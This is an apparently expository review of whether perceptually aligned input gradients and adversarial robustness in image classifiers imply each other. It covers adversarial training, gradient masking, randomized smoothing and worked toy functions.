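# Perceptually Aligned Gradients and Adversarial Robustness: Whether One Can Occur Without the Other

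## Adversarial robustness and gradients that look meaningful

An image classifier's input gradient is the derivative of its output, or of its training loss, with respect to each pixel of the image. Displayed as a picture, the input gradient of an ordinary classifier looks like static. Some classifiers have perceptually aligned gradients, which follow the edges and outlines of the object in the photograph. Changing the photograph little by little along such a classifier's gradient for "dog" adds dog features to it. Most of these classifiers also resist adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image that an attacker computes to make the classifier err. Researchers drew attention to this overlap in 2018 and have since tried to find out whether robustness leads to aligned gradients, whether aligned gradients lead to robustness, or whether both follow from something else. The answer matters because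 people often take a meaningful-looking gradient as a sign that a model has learned what its classes mean.

### Classifiers, input gradients and attacks

An image classifier maps pixel values to class scores. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, is a list of 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel). The network turns the list into ten numbers z₁ to z₁₀, the logits, and the softmax function makes probabilities of them:

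pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy L = −log pₖ, where k is the correct class. This loss is near zero when pₖ is close to 1 and grows without limit as pₖ approaches 0.

Training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. The same machinery also gives the derivative with respect to the pixels while the weights stay fixed, and that is the input gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out for the cross-entropy:

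∇ₓL = −(1 − pₖ) ∇ₓzₖ + Σ pⱼ ∇ₓzⱼ (sum over all wrong classes j)

The input gradient is a combination of the logits' gradients, weighted by the probabilities. It has as many entries as the image, so one can display it as an image. A large entry means that a small change to that pixel would change the loss a lot. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on adversarial robustness, treats this display as the simplest kind of saliency map, a picture of which pixels matter most to a prediction. Some papers differentiate the logit or log-probability of a class instead of the loss, in which case a step along the gradient raises that class's score.

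Attackers also use the input gradient, to create adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image x + δ that the classifier gets wrong even though the change δ is too small to alter what a person sees. Researchers define "small" with a threat model, the set of changes the attacker may make. As Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) point out in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, this set would ideally contain every change that leaves a human observer's answer the same, but nobody can define such a set rigorously. The usual substitute is a ball of radius ε around the image. In the L∞ norm, each colour value may change by at most ε. In the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may be at most ε. The most common setting for CIFAR-10 is the L∞ ball with ε = 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale of 256 levels.

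The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the image or at a random point near it, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. For the L∞ ball one step reads

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

where α is the step size and Π the projection onto the ball. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead.

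Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built PGD into training. Their method, adversarial training, aims at a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, k) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, Δ for the threat model, and E for the average over training images x with labels k. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images it produces. In practice, the procedure alternates between running PGD on a batch of images with the current weights and updating the weights on the perturbed images. By Danskin's theorem, this update is a valid descent direction if the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily. Their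 CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified test images, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255.

The second of those figures is an estimate of robust accuracy. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define robust accuracy as the fraction of test images for which no perturbation within the ball causes an error. Experimenters can't search a whole ball in 3,072 dimensions, so they report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks they tried. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find errors that the others missed. Salvatore and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 0% for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images.

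Weak attacks can make a model look much more robust than it is, as Croce and Hein showed with AutoAttack, now the usual test of robustness. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and Square Attack searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the gap was more than ten percentage points. Robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, but from 31.4% to zero for one rival defence.

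Part of the trouble was gradient masking, in which a model's gradients don't point the attack toward errors that exist nearby. The formula for ∇ₓL shows one way this happens. If pₖ is almost exactly 1, every term is almost zero, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any of the classifier's answers. On one CIFAR-10 model, apparent accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack but 40.22% under the full ensemble. Masking also matters for pictures of gradients, because it shows that two classifiers can give the same answer to every image and still have different input gradients.

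### The first observations

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) mainly studied how adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean images, but they also displayed the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and a version of the large photograph collection ImageNet reduced to a handful of broad classes such as dog and bird. They only clipped extreme values and rescaled the gradients for display. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks picked out edges and other features of the object. Researchers had previously needed elaborate techniques to get anything readable from a standard network's gradients.

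Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with far larger perturbations than the networks had faced in training. The L2 radius was 4.7 on CIFAR-10, against 0.314 in training, and 40 on the reduced ImageNet, against 1. Attacking a standard network produced a noisy version of the starting photograph, while attacking a robust network often produced an image that a person would put in another class. This procedure, now usually run with a target class chosen in advance, is the large-ε test. They also took the result as evidence against gradient masking, since a gradient that leads to recognizable images of other classes is evidently of some use to an attacker.

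Tsipras and colleagues explain the effect by invariance. People do not react to tiny pixel changes, and adversarial training makes a network stop reacting to them too, so the changes it still responds to should be closer to the ones people notice. This is plausible, but many functions ignore small perturbations without otherwise resembling human vision, and the argument does not distinguish the human-like ones from the rest. Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments exploratory. They also mention earlier work by Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalized the size of the input gradient during training and found more readable gradients in digit and character recognition, so the effect was not exclusive to adversarial training.

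A year later, much the same group used these gradients to generate images. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used only a classifier and PGD. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images, drew a random seed image from it, and took 60 gradient steps to lower the loss for that class while staying within L2 distance 40 of the seed. The ImageNet classifier, adversarially trained at radius 3, classified only 45% of images correctly, but the method still produced recognizable objects from a wide range of ImageNet's thousand classes. With small changes to the objective, the same method filled in missing patches, sharpened low-resolution images and turned horses into zebras. The seed already has some of the typical colours and layout of its class, so not everything in the finished image comes from the gradient.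 But a standard classifier needs hand-made or learned constraints in addition to the gradient to produce anything comparable.

### One name for three phenomena

The term "perceptually aligned gradients" is usually credited to Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, found that papers were using the term for three different phenomena.

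In one sense, the gradient at a single image is perceptually aligned if it highlights the parts of the image that matter to a person and not distractors, which carry no information about the label. The gradient pictures of Tsipras and colleagues are examples of this sense.

The term can also refer to image synthesis, as in the work of Santurkar and colleagues. Kaur and colleagues define it in this sense, to mean that repeated gradient ascent on the score of a target class yields an image that resembles the class. They found this behaviour in smoothed classifiers, which average a network's outputs over noisy copies of the input, as well as in adversarially trained ones.

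Lastly there is SmoothGrad, a visualization method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image:

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇ₓf(x + ηᵢ), with each ηᵢ drawn from a Gaussian

Here f is the class score. SmoothGrad's averaged gradients look sharper than a single gradient of the same network. Averaging and differentiation can be done in either order, so with enough samples the result approaches the gradient of the averaged function, which is a smoothed classifier. A clean SmoothGrad image of a standard network therefore shows the gradient of a different, more robust model, and SmoothGrad does not make the standard network itself any harder to attack.

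The paper by Ganz and colleagues uses both meanings. Srinivas and colleagues list it under the single-gradient meaning, which fits its definition of the property as input gradients being "semantically aligned with human perception". But to test whether a model has the property, Ganz and colleagues run a targeted large-ε attack and look for features of the target class, which is the synthesis meaning.

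A single gradient describes how the model responds to very small changes around one image, and robust accuracy also concerns only that small region. A synthesized image is the sum of dozens of gradients, most of them taken at points far outside the threat model. In the ImageNet experiments of Santurkar and colleagues, the synthesis radius was more than thirteen times the training radius. Robust accuracy does not determine how a model behaves at such distances. The two kinds of picture can also disagree. Steps in a consistent direction add up over a long run while erratic ones tend to cancel, so a pattern too faint to notice in one gradient can become obvious after sixty.

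### Two ways of measuring alignment

Most studies measure alignment by running the large-ε test on a few images and printing the results for the reader to judge whether the target class has appeared. The contrast between standard and adversarially trained networks is strong enough that few would dispute it. Finer comparisons are harder because the test gives no score. It cannot rank two robust models whose images look about equally good, and it has no threshold for counting a model as aligned. The result also depends on the choice of images, the radius and the viewer, who usually knows which class to look for. Santurkar and colleagues guarded against flattering choices by showing randomly selected examples. Even so, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* noted in 2020 that the case for human alignment rested mostly on visualizations and had not been formally validated, which would have required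 extensive experiments with human subjects.

Santurkar and colleagues reported two scores for their synthesized ImageNet images, and the two gave conflicting results. The Inception Score is higher when another network classifies the images confidently. Their images got 259.0, beating the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares generated images with real ones as a population, and lower is better. On this measure their images got 36.0 and BigGAN's got 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the conflict to their images being, in effect, adversarial examples. Such examples often carry over from one network to another, so the network used to compute the Inception Score may classify the images confidently for reasons that have little to do with how they look.

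Srinivas and colleagues took another route and compared the gradient directly with a reference. Ideally the reference would be the gradient of the Bayes optimal classifier, the best classifier anyone could build with perfect knowledge of how the images arise. Nobody has that classifier. As a stand-in they used the score, the gradient of the log-density of the data with respect to the input, which diffusion models estimate. A diffusion model contains a denoiser D that turns an image with noise of level σ into a cleaner one, and the score follows from it:

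score(x) = (D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

The score thus points from the image toward its denoised version. They compared it with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, which feeds two images into AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and measures how similar the activations inside are. LPIPS agrees well with people's judgements of which images look alike. Because it gives a number, one can plot alignment against the strength of robust training or compare training methods.

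The weakness of this measure lies in the reference. It takes for granted that an aligned gradient resembles the score, and Bayes' rule shows why the two need not coincide. For a perfect classifier,

∇ₓ log p(k | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | k) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

The first term on the right is the score for class k, which points toward whatever would make the image a more probable picture of that class, including its background and lighting. The second term subtracts whatever would make it a more probable picture in general. This leaves the part that tells the classes apart, which is all the classifier needs. A gradient that highlighted only a dog's head might therefore look meaningful to any viewer and still match the score of the whole photograph poorly. Ganz and colleagues similarly note that there are countless perceptually meaningful ways to push an image toward a class. A measure with a single reference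 picture rewards only one of them. LPIPS is also meant for comparing photographs, not gradients. Srinivas and colleagues list the proxy as a limitation, but they also print the gradients, which do look best near where the measured alignment peaks. That is reassuring for the models they tried, although it relies on human judgment again.

### What people infer from the pictures

Most researchers also interpret the pictures they describe. Tsipras and colleagues wrote that robust models learn representations that align better with human perception, and Ganz and colleagues say the prevailing hypothesis is that these models learn features closer to those of human vision. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) extends the finding to networks that label every pixel of an image and adds that aligned gradients can help people understand why a model made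 a certain choice.

The idea still guides the design of new methods. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) looks for changes to an image that would alter a classifier's decision, and uses adversarially trained networks to keep those changes meaningful to people. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier to steer an image generator toward a class. It is partly motivated by Srinivas and Fleuret's 2021 result that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Good pictures are enough for steering a generator, but they are not enough to support a claim about what the classifier has learned.

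That claim concerns learned semantics, meaning a model's reliance on the features that make an image belong to its class rather than on other features that happen to predict the label. Following the gradient for "zebra" produces stripes, so adding stripes must raise the zebra score, at least along that path. The picture supports this step directly. It gives much weaker support to the further inferences that the classifier uses stripes to recognize ordinary photographs of zebras, and that it does not also rely on something else, such as grassland.

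Robust training does not by itself guarantee that a classifier learns semantics. When Santurkar and colleagues trained an L∞-robust classifier only on horses and zebras, their attempt to turn zebras into horses failed because the classifier appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. The resulting image exposed this shortcut, which is a reason to look at such images. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph and followed the class gradient until the network assigned the class more than 90% probability. Across 18 networks, the resulting images filled fewer dimensions of pixel space as robust accuracy rose, as one would hope. But even for the most robust networks, they spread over vastly more dimensions than real photographs of a class do, and they began to look right to a person for only a few classes. Following a network's gradient can therefore add a convincing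 dog to a photograph even though the same network confidently classifies some patterned noise as a dog, so it is unclear what the convincing dog shows about how the network recognizes dogs.

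## Why neither property guarantees the other

Researchers often say the link between robustness and aligned gradients runs "in both directions", as *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) does. That phrase can refer to four different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Kaur and colleagues suggested that perceptually aligned gradients may be a general property of robust classifiers. The stronger claim, that robustness always produces aligned gradients, would be refuted by a single classifier that withstands strong attacks but whose gradients look meaningless to people.

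The converse claim is that aligned gradients are enough to make a classifier robust. A single classifier that has aligned gradients but is fooled by an attack within the threat model would refute it. Ganz and colleagues ask in their title whether aligned gradients imply robustness, but their experiments test the weaker claim that training networks for alignment makes them more robust.

That weaker claim is that changing one property causes the other to change. Exceptions don't refute it, since alignment could raise robustness without making it high. The test is to change the alignment of a network's gradients, keep everything else the same, and see whether robustness changes. This is difficult because training that changes the gradient's direction usually also shrinks it, and a smaller gradient can make a network harder to attack regardless of how the gradient looks. Noack, Ahern and colleagues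 (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the two effects. They trained networks to match gradient images taken from a robust network, then repeated the training with more and more of the pixels in those images shuffled. On MNIST, robust accuracy fell as the shuffling increased, even though the gradients also got smaller, so gradient size can't explain the fall.

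A third factor may also cause both properties. Srinivas and colleagues propose off-manifold robustness, which means that a network is less sensitive to changes that move an image off the data manifold (the surface near which natural images are assumed to lie) than to changes along it. A network that had off-manifold robustness but lacked adversarial robustness or aligned gradients would count against the proposal. So would an experiment in which changing gradient alignment changed adversarial robustness while off-manifold robustness stayed fixed.

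Real networks provide evidence that neither property guarantees the other. For example, *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) describes networks with aligned gradients and little robustness. But a few functions that can be worked out by hand are enough to show this, and they also show why the two properties so often appear together.

### The linear case

Suppose that all the data lie on a line through the origin, in the direction of a unit vector u, with one class on the positive side and the other on the negative side. Let v be a unit vector perpendicular to u. One can think of u as the pattern of pixel changes that turns a cat into a dog, and of v as a pattern of static. The classifier computes

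f(x) = w·x, with w = u + kv

and answers according to the sign of f. Its input gradient is w at every point, and k measures how strongly it reacts to the static. No data point contains any of v, so every value of k gives the same answers on the data.

Take the data point mu, at distance m from the origin. The decision boundary is the set of points where f = 0, and the shortest way to reach it is to move straight along w. The length of that move is

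distance = f(mu) / ‖w‖ = m / √(1 + k²)

The cosine of the angle between w and u, a natural measure of alignment here, is 1 / √(1 + k²). The distance is therefore m times the cosine, so for a fixed m, robustness is proportional to alignment. For m = 10 and k = 3, the cosine is 0.316 and the distance is 3.16. For k = 0, the gradient is exactly u and the distance is 10.

A little noise in each direction is enough to spoil both. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,071 directions perpendicular to u. If w has a component of only 0.1 along each of them, the cosine drops to 0.18 and the distance falls from 10 to 1.8. The gradient would look mostly like noise when displayed as a picture.

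Something similar happens when linear classifiers learn from real data. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes linear support vector machines trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with different amounts of regularization (a penalty that discourages large weights). With strong regularization, the weight vector was about 4 degrees from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and it looked like that difference. With weak regularization, the angle grew to about 83 degrees, the weights looked like random noise, and much smaller changes fooled the classifier. In an extreme case, a classifier trained on rescaled data got only 1.5% of test digits wrong, yet changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ in pixel distance could fool it.

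In the linear model, alignment and robustness both depend on k, the sensitivity to directions in which the data do not vary. Changing one also changes the other unless the data move too. This makes k a simple example of a third factor, and it makes little sense to ask whether alignment causes robustness or the reverse.

Even here, alignment guarantees robustness only in proportion to m. If the data lie 0.1 from the origin, a perfectly aligned classifier still has a boundary 0.1 away, which may be within the perturbation size the threat model allows. The vector u is also meaningful only by assumption. The model requires just that the classes differ along u, and they could differ in the background as easily as in the animal.

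*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyses a case in which the perpendicular directions do carry information. Each class is a Gaussian cloud, with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ that describes how the data spread. The most accurate classifier has the gradient Σ⁻¹μ. It puts a lot of weight on directions in which the data barely vary, because a small shift there is strong evidence about the class. Adversarial training in the L2 norm mixes the learned covariance with the identity matrix, which reduces the weight on those directions. In the worst case over possible means, the gradient ends up closer to the line joining the two class means. Robust training improves alignment here by discarding useful evidence, which can lower accuracy.

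### Alignment with the image itself

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, took the linear identity as the starting point for a study of neural networks. They had no vector u to compare with, so they used the image. Their alignment is

α(x) = |x · ∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

which is the length of the image times the absolute cosine between the image and the gradient. For a linear two-class classifier without a constant term, α(x) is exactly the distance to the boundary. At the point mu it gives the same m / √(1 + k²) as before.

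Adding a constant is enough to break the identity. The classifier u·x − 9.9 has a perfectly aligned gradient, and at the point 10u its alignment α is 10, but the boundary is only 0.1 away. Neural networks contain many such constants, called biases. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, Etmann and colleagues split each logit into the product of image and gradient plus a remainder that comes from the biases. They then derived the bound

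linearized distance ≤ alignment + |β| / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the difference between the winning logit and its closest rival, β is the bias remainder of that difference, and the alignment is computed with g. The linearized distance is the distance from x to the decision boundary if the network kept its slope at x everywhere. The inequality implies that a large linearized distance requires strong alignment or a large bias term, but it allows strong alignment with a small distance.

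To test how far the relation holds in practice, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned an ImageNet network at seven settings, each with a different penalty on the size of the loss gradient. On ImageNet, the networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment also rose, but it levelled off once the median linearized distance reached about 2.4. Around that point, the bias terms grew from a negligible share of the difference between the logits to more than half of it.

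Within a single MNIST network, the images with better-aligned gradients were also further from the boundary, but within a single ImageNet network there was no visible correlation. Etmann and colleagues attribute this difference to the ImageNet networks being much less linear. The rise in the medians shows that more robust ImageNet networks tend to have better-aligned gradients, but within one of these networks, gradient alignment doesn't identify which images are hard to attack.

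Their α is also an imperfect proxy for what people find meaningful. Black pixels in MNIST have the value zero, so they add nothing to the product of image and gradient. Highlighting the missing stroke that would turn a 3 into an 8 therefore does not raise α, although a person would find it informative. α also depends on how one scales and centres the pixel values.

### Two functions that separate the properties

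With a nonlinear function, alignment and robustness can come apart completely. Consider

g(x) = u·x − (1 − cos(100 v·x))

h(x) = u·x + 0.05 sin(100 v·x)

On the line where the data lie, v·x is zero, so both functions equal u·x. They give every data point the same score as the perfectly aligned linear classifier, and no test on such data could tell the three apart. More generally, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that if the data lie on a smooth lower-dimensional surface, one can choose a function's derivatives perpendicular to the surface almost at will without changing its values on the surface.

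At the point x = u, where u·x = 1 and v·x = 0, the gradient of g is exactly u, so its alignment is perfect. After a step of length t along v, however, the value of g is cos(100t), which reaches zero at t = π/200, or about 0.016. The boundary of the linear classifier u·x is at distance 1, more than 60 times as far. Because the gradient at x has no component along v, an attack that starts exactly there moves along u and greatly overestimates the distance to the boundary of g. This is an example of gradient masking. An attack that starts from a random nearby point avoids this error, because at a distance of only 0.001 along v the gradient is already about u − 10v and its cosine with u has dropped to 0.1.

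By contrast, h is almost as robust as the perfectly aligned linear classifier despite its poorly aligned gradient. The gradient at x is u + 5v, which has a cosine of only 0.196 with u and would look mostly like static. But the sine term can lower h by at most 0.05, so to change the sign of h, an attacker must bring u·x down from 1 to 0.05 or less, which takes a step of length at least 0.95.

Image synthesis by following the gradient of h succeeds, even though a single gradient of h fails to show the meaningful direction, u. Suppose one repeatedly adds 0.001 times the current gradient to the point. The first step goes mostly along v. As v·x grows, the slope along v shrinks, and it vanishes at v·x = π/200, the top of the first ripple. By the tenth step the gradient is almost exactly u, and from then on the point moves along u. After a total displacement of 1, the displacement along v is still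 only about 0.016. The steps must be small, because with a multiplier above 0.004 the point overshoots the top of the ripple and never settles there.

Synthesis also works for g if the steps are small enough, because the walk can drift only about 0.031 along v before the slope pushes it back. So g passes both the single-gradient test and the synthesis test at x, even though an attacker can change its prediction by moving x only 0.016.

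### A gradient at one point and robustness over a ball

These cases are possible because the gradient at x describes the function only in the immediate neighbourhood of x, while robustness depends on its values throughout a ball. What links the two is the sum of all the slopes along the way:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tδ) · δ dt

The slope of g along v is zero at the start and very steep a little further on. The slope of h along v is steep at the start but soon changes sign, and the rises and falls in h cancel.

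To guarantee robustness from gradients, one therefore needs to know them over the whole ball. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved such a guarantee. In the two-class case with the L2 norm, the answer cannot change within radius R if

R ≤ f(x) / (largest ‖∇f(y)‖ for any y within R of x)

For linear classifiers the guarantee is exact. For g the guarantee gives a radius of about 0.011, somewhat below the true 0.016, and for h it gives 0.196, far below the true 0.95. The formula uses the size of the gradients but not their direction, so whether a person can recognize anything in them does not affect the guaranteed radius.

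Trained networks need not be as badly behaved as g and h. In the networks of Etmann and colleagues, the linearized distance correlated closely with the distance a strong attack needed, so the gradients at an image indicated fairly well how the network behaved near it. But those networks were all trained with a penalty on gradient size. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) compared a CIFAR-10 network before and after brief adversarial training, using perturbations of up to 4/255 in the L∞ norm. Before the training, a single-step attack along the sign of the gradient left 38.0% accuracy and 20 steps of PGD left 0.2%, so the single step missed more than a third of the errors that PGD found. After it, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so the single step found nearly as many errors as PGD.

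Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced the change to curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes from point to point, which adversarial training sharply reduced. To check that the reduction was more than a side effect, they trained another network with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. At ε = 8/255, that network kept 36.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 43.7% for an adversarially trained network and zero for an ordinary one.

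Low curvature brings a network closer to the linear case, where alignment and robustness increase together. This helps explain why adversarially trained networks so often have both. But low curvature does not determine which way the gradient points. A network could be almost linear around every photograph and resist small perturbations, yet still distinguish horses from zebras by the colour of the sky.

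## Aligned gradients in randomized-smoothing classifiers

Kaur and colleagues found aligned gradients in smoothed classifiers, which do not need adversarial training. But these classifiers are provably robust, and they differ from an ordinary network both in their training images and in averaging predictions over noisy copies of the input. Any of these three properties could have produced the alignment.

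### The certified radius

Randomized smoothing starts from a network f, called the base network, that turns an image into class probabilities. The smoothed classifier scores an image by the average

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + η)], with η drawn from a Gaussian

and answers with the class that has the highest average. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. At σ = 0.5, the copies are covered in heavy static.

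Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move an image before the answer can change. If p₁ and p₂ are the highest and second-highest scores, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

changes the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

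The two-class case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the base network classifies 90% of the noisy copies correctly. In the worst case, the other 10% all lie on one side of the cloud of copies, behind a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, or a distance of 0.64. Moving the image 0.64 toward that boundary puts half the cloud behind it, and any shorter move leaves the correct class with a majority. The proof assumes nothing about the base network, and Cohen and colleagues also showed that the scores alone can't guarantee a larger radius. Their formula uses vote counts, with one vote per noisy copy, while Kaur and colleagues state the same formula for averaged probabilities.

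Nobody can compute the average exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each test image through the base network and used a lower confidence limit for p₁, which left at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. With σ = 0.25, their classifier classified 67% of clean images correctly. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5, the share of test images classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, was 49%. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%. A stronger attack can't lower the certified accuracies, so gradient masking can't explain the robustness of smoothed classifiers.

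A smoothed classifier is accurate only if its base network classifies noisy images well. Images have so many dimensions that almost none of the noisy copies lies close to the original photograph, so a training set of only clean photographs contains nothing like them. Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise with the same σ to the training images. This is standard practice, although Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that it can't be expected to help without stronger assumptions about the data distribution.

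Like Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee, the randomized-smoothing guarantee limits the size of the gradient but not its direction. For any base network, a smoothed probability can change by at most 1/(σ√(2π)) per unit of L2 distance, or about 0.8 at σ = 0.5. This bound gives no reason to expect that following the gradient for "dog" will add a dog to the image.

### What Kaur and colleagues found

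Their base network was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, which Cohen and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with noise. In the main experiments, σ was 0.5. Kaur and colleagues picked photographs and target classes at random and ran PGD for 300 steps, keeping the image within L2 distance 40 of the original. At each step they estimated the direction from 20 noisy copies:

(1/20) Σᵢ ∇ₓzₜ(x + ηᵢ)

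where zₜ is the logit of the target class. They ran the same large-ε test on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network produced a grainy version of the original photograph. The smoothed and adversarially trained networks both produced images that resembled the target class.

They also repeated the synthesis experiment of Santurkar and colleagues, starting from random seeds instead of photographs. The images again looked like their classes but often lacked overall coherence. A synthesized image of a solar dish, for instance, showed several overlapping dishes.

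These images lie far outside the certified region, since the distance of 40 is more than sixty times the radius of 0.64 in the worked case. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, a change of 0.64 alters each colour value by less than half a step on a 256-level brightness scale, while a change of 40 alters it by about 26 steps. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies got the same answer, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 would be only about 1.9. Kaur and colleagues used a step size of 0.7, so the first step could already leave a ball of radius 0.64.

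Kaur and colleagues then compared classifiers with σ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. PGD tended to scatter features of the target class across the image at the lowest noise level, and to produce a single coherent instance of the class at the highest. A higher σ also makes a smoothed classifier more robust and less accurate, so the more robust classifiers produced more coherent images. However, σ set the noise in both training and averaging, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered.

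Making a classifier much more robust did not always improve the images generated with it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Their method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier and trains the base network on noisy copies of the resulting image. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2. Kaur and colleagues generated images with SmoothAdv networks at σ of 0.5 and 1.0 and saw no large difference in quality compared with images from networks trained with noise alone. Alignment may stop improving once a classifier is moderately robust, or inspecting a few dozen images may be too crude to detect the improvement.

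Kaur and colleagues also varied the number of noisy copies per step from 1 to 75 and saw little change above 20. With a single copy, the images were somewhat less developed (a terrier had fewer ears, for example), but the method still worked fairly well. Averaging may still matter, because if each step draws fresh noise, a run with one copy per step adds up gradients from 300 noisy images, and the erratic parts of those gradients tend to cancel.

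The function that Kaur and colleagues maximized also differs from the one that carries the certificate. They maximized the average logit of the target class, while the certificate applies to averaged probabilities or votes, which can favour a different class. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and ten noisy copies of an input. On nine copies the logit of A is 1 higher than that of B, and on the tenth it is 20 lower. The average difference is −1.1, which favours B. But A wins nine of the ten votes and has an average probability of 0.66, so the smoothed classifier predicts A. Adding the same amount to every logit also leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so part of a single logit's gradient may have no bearing on the classifier's predictions.

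Kaur and colleagues also generated images by raising the averaged probability. They judged that these looked less like the target class and used the averaged logit for nearly all their figures. Most of the published images therefore show what raises the base network's averaged logit under noise, which is only indirect evidence about the function that the theorem certifies.

The main experiments found aligned gradients in a second family of robust classifiers without using adversarial training, so these gradients can't be peculiar to that method. But every network in the study that produced good pictures was robust, and the only one that produced bad pictures was an ordinary network with neither noise training nor averaging. The results would have been the same if robustness had no effect on the pictures and either noise training or averaging was enough to produce good ones.

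### Averaging without training on noise

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) showed that averaging a network's gradients over noisy copies of an input can make them cleaner without retraining the network. The effect is easy to calculate for the rippled function from the previous section, u·x + 0.05 sin(100 v·x), whose gradient at x = u has a cosine of only 0.196 with the meaningful direction u. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ keeps the sine wave's wavelength but multiplies its height by exp(−(100σ)²/2). At σ = 0.03 this factor is 0.011, so the slope along v falls from 5 to 0.056 and the cosine rises to 0.998. With only 20 samples, the average still contains random error, and the cosine is more often around 0.85.

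The averaging hardly changes the robustness of this function. An attacker must move the point at least 0.95 to cross the boundary before averaging, and at least 0.999 after. The gradient can therefore change from noise to an almost perfect image of u while the classifier becomes only about 5% harder to attack.

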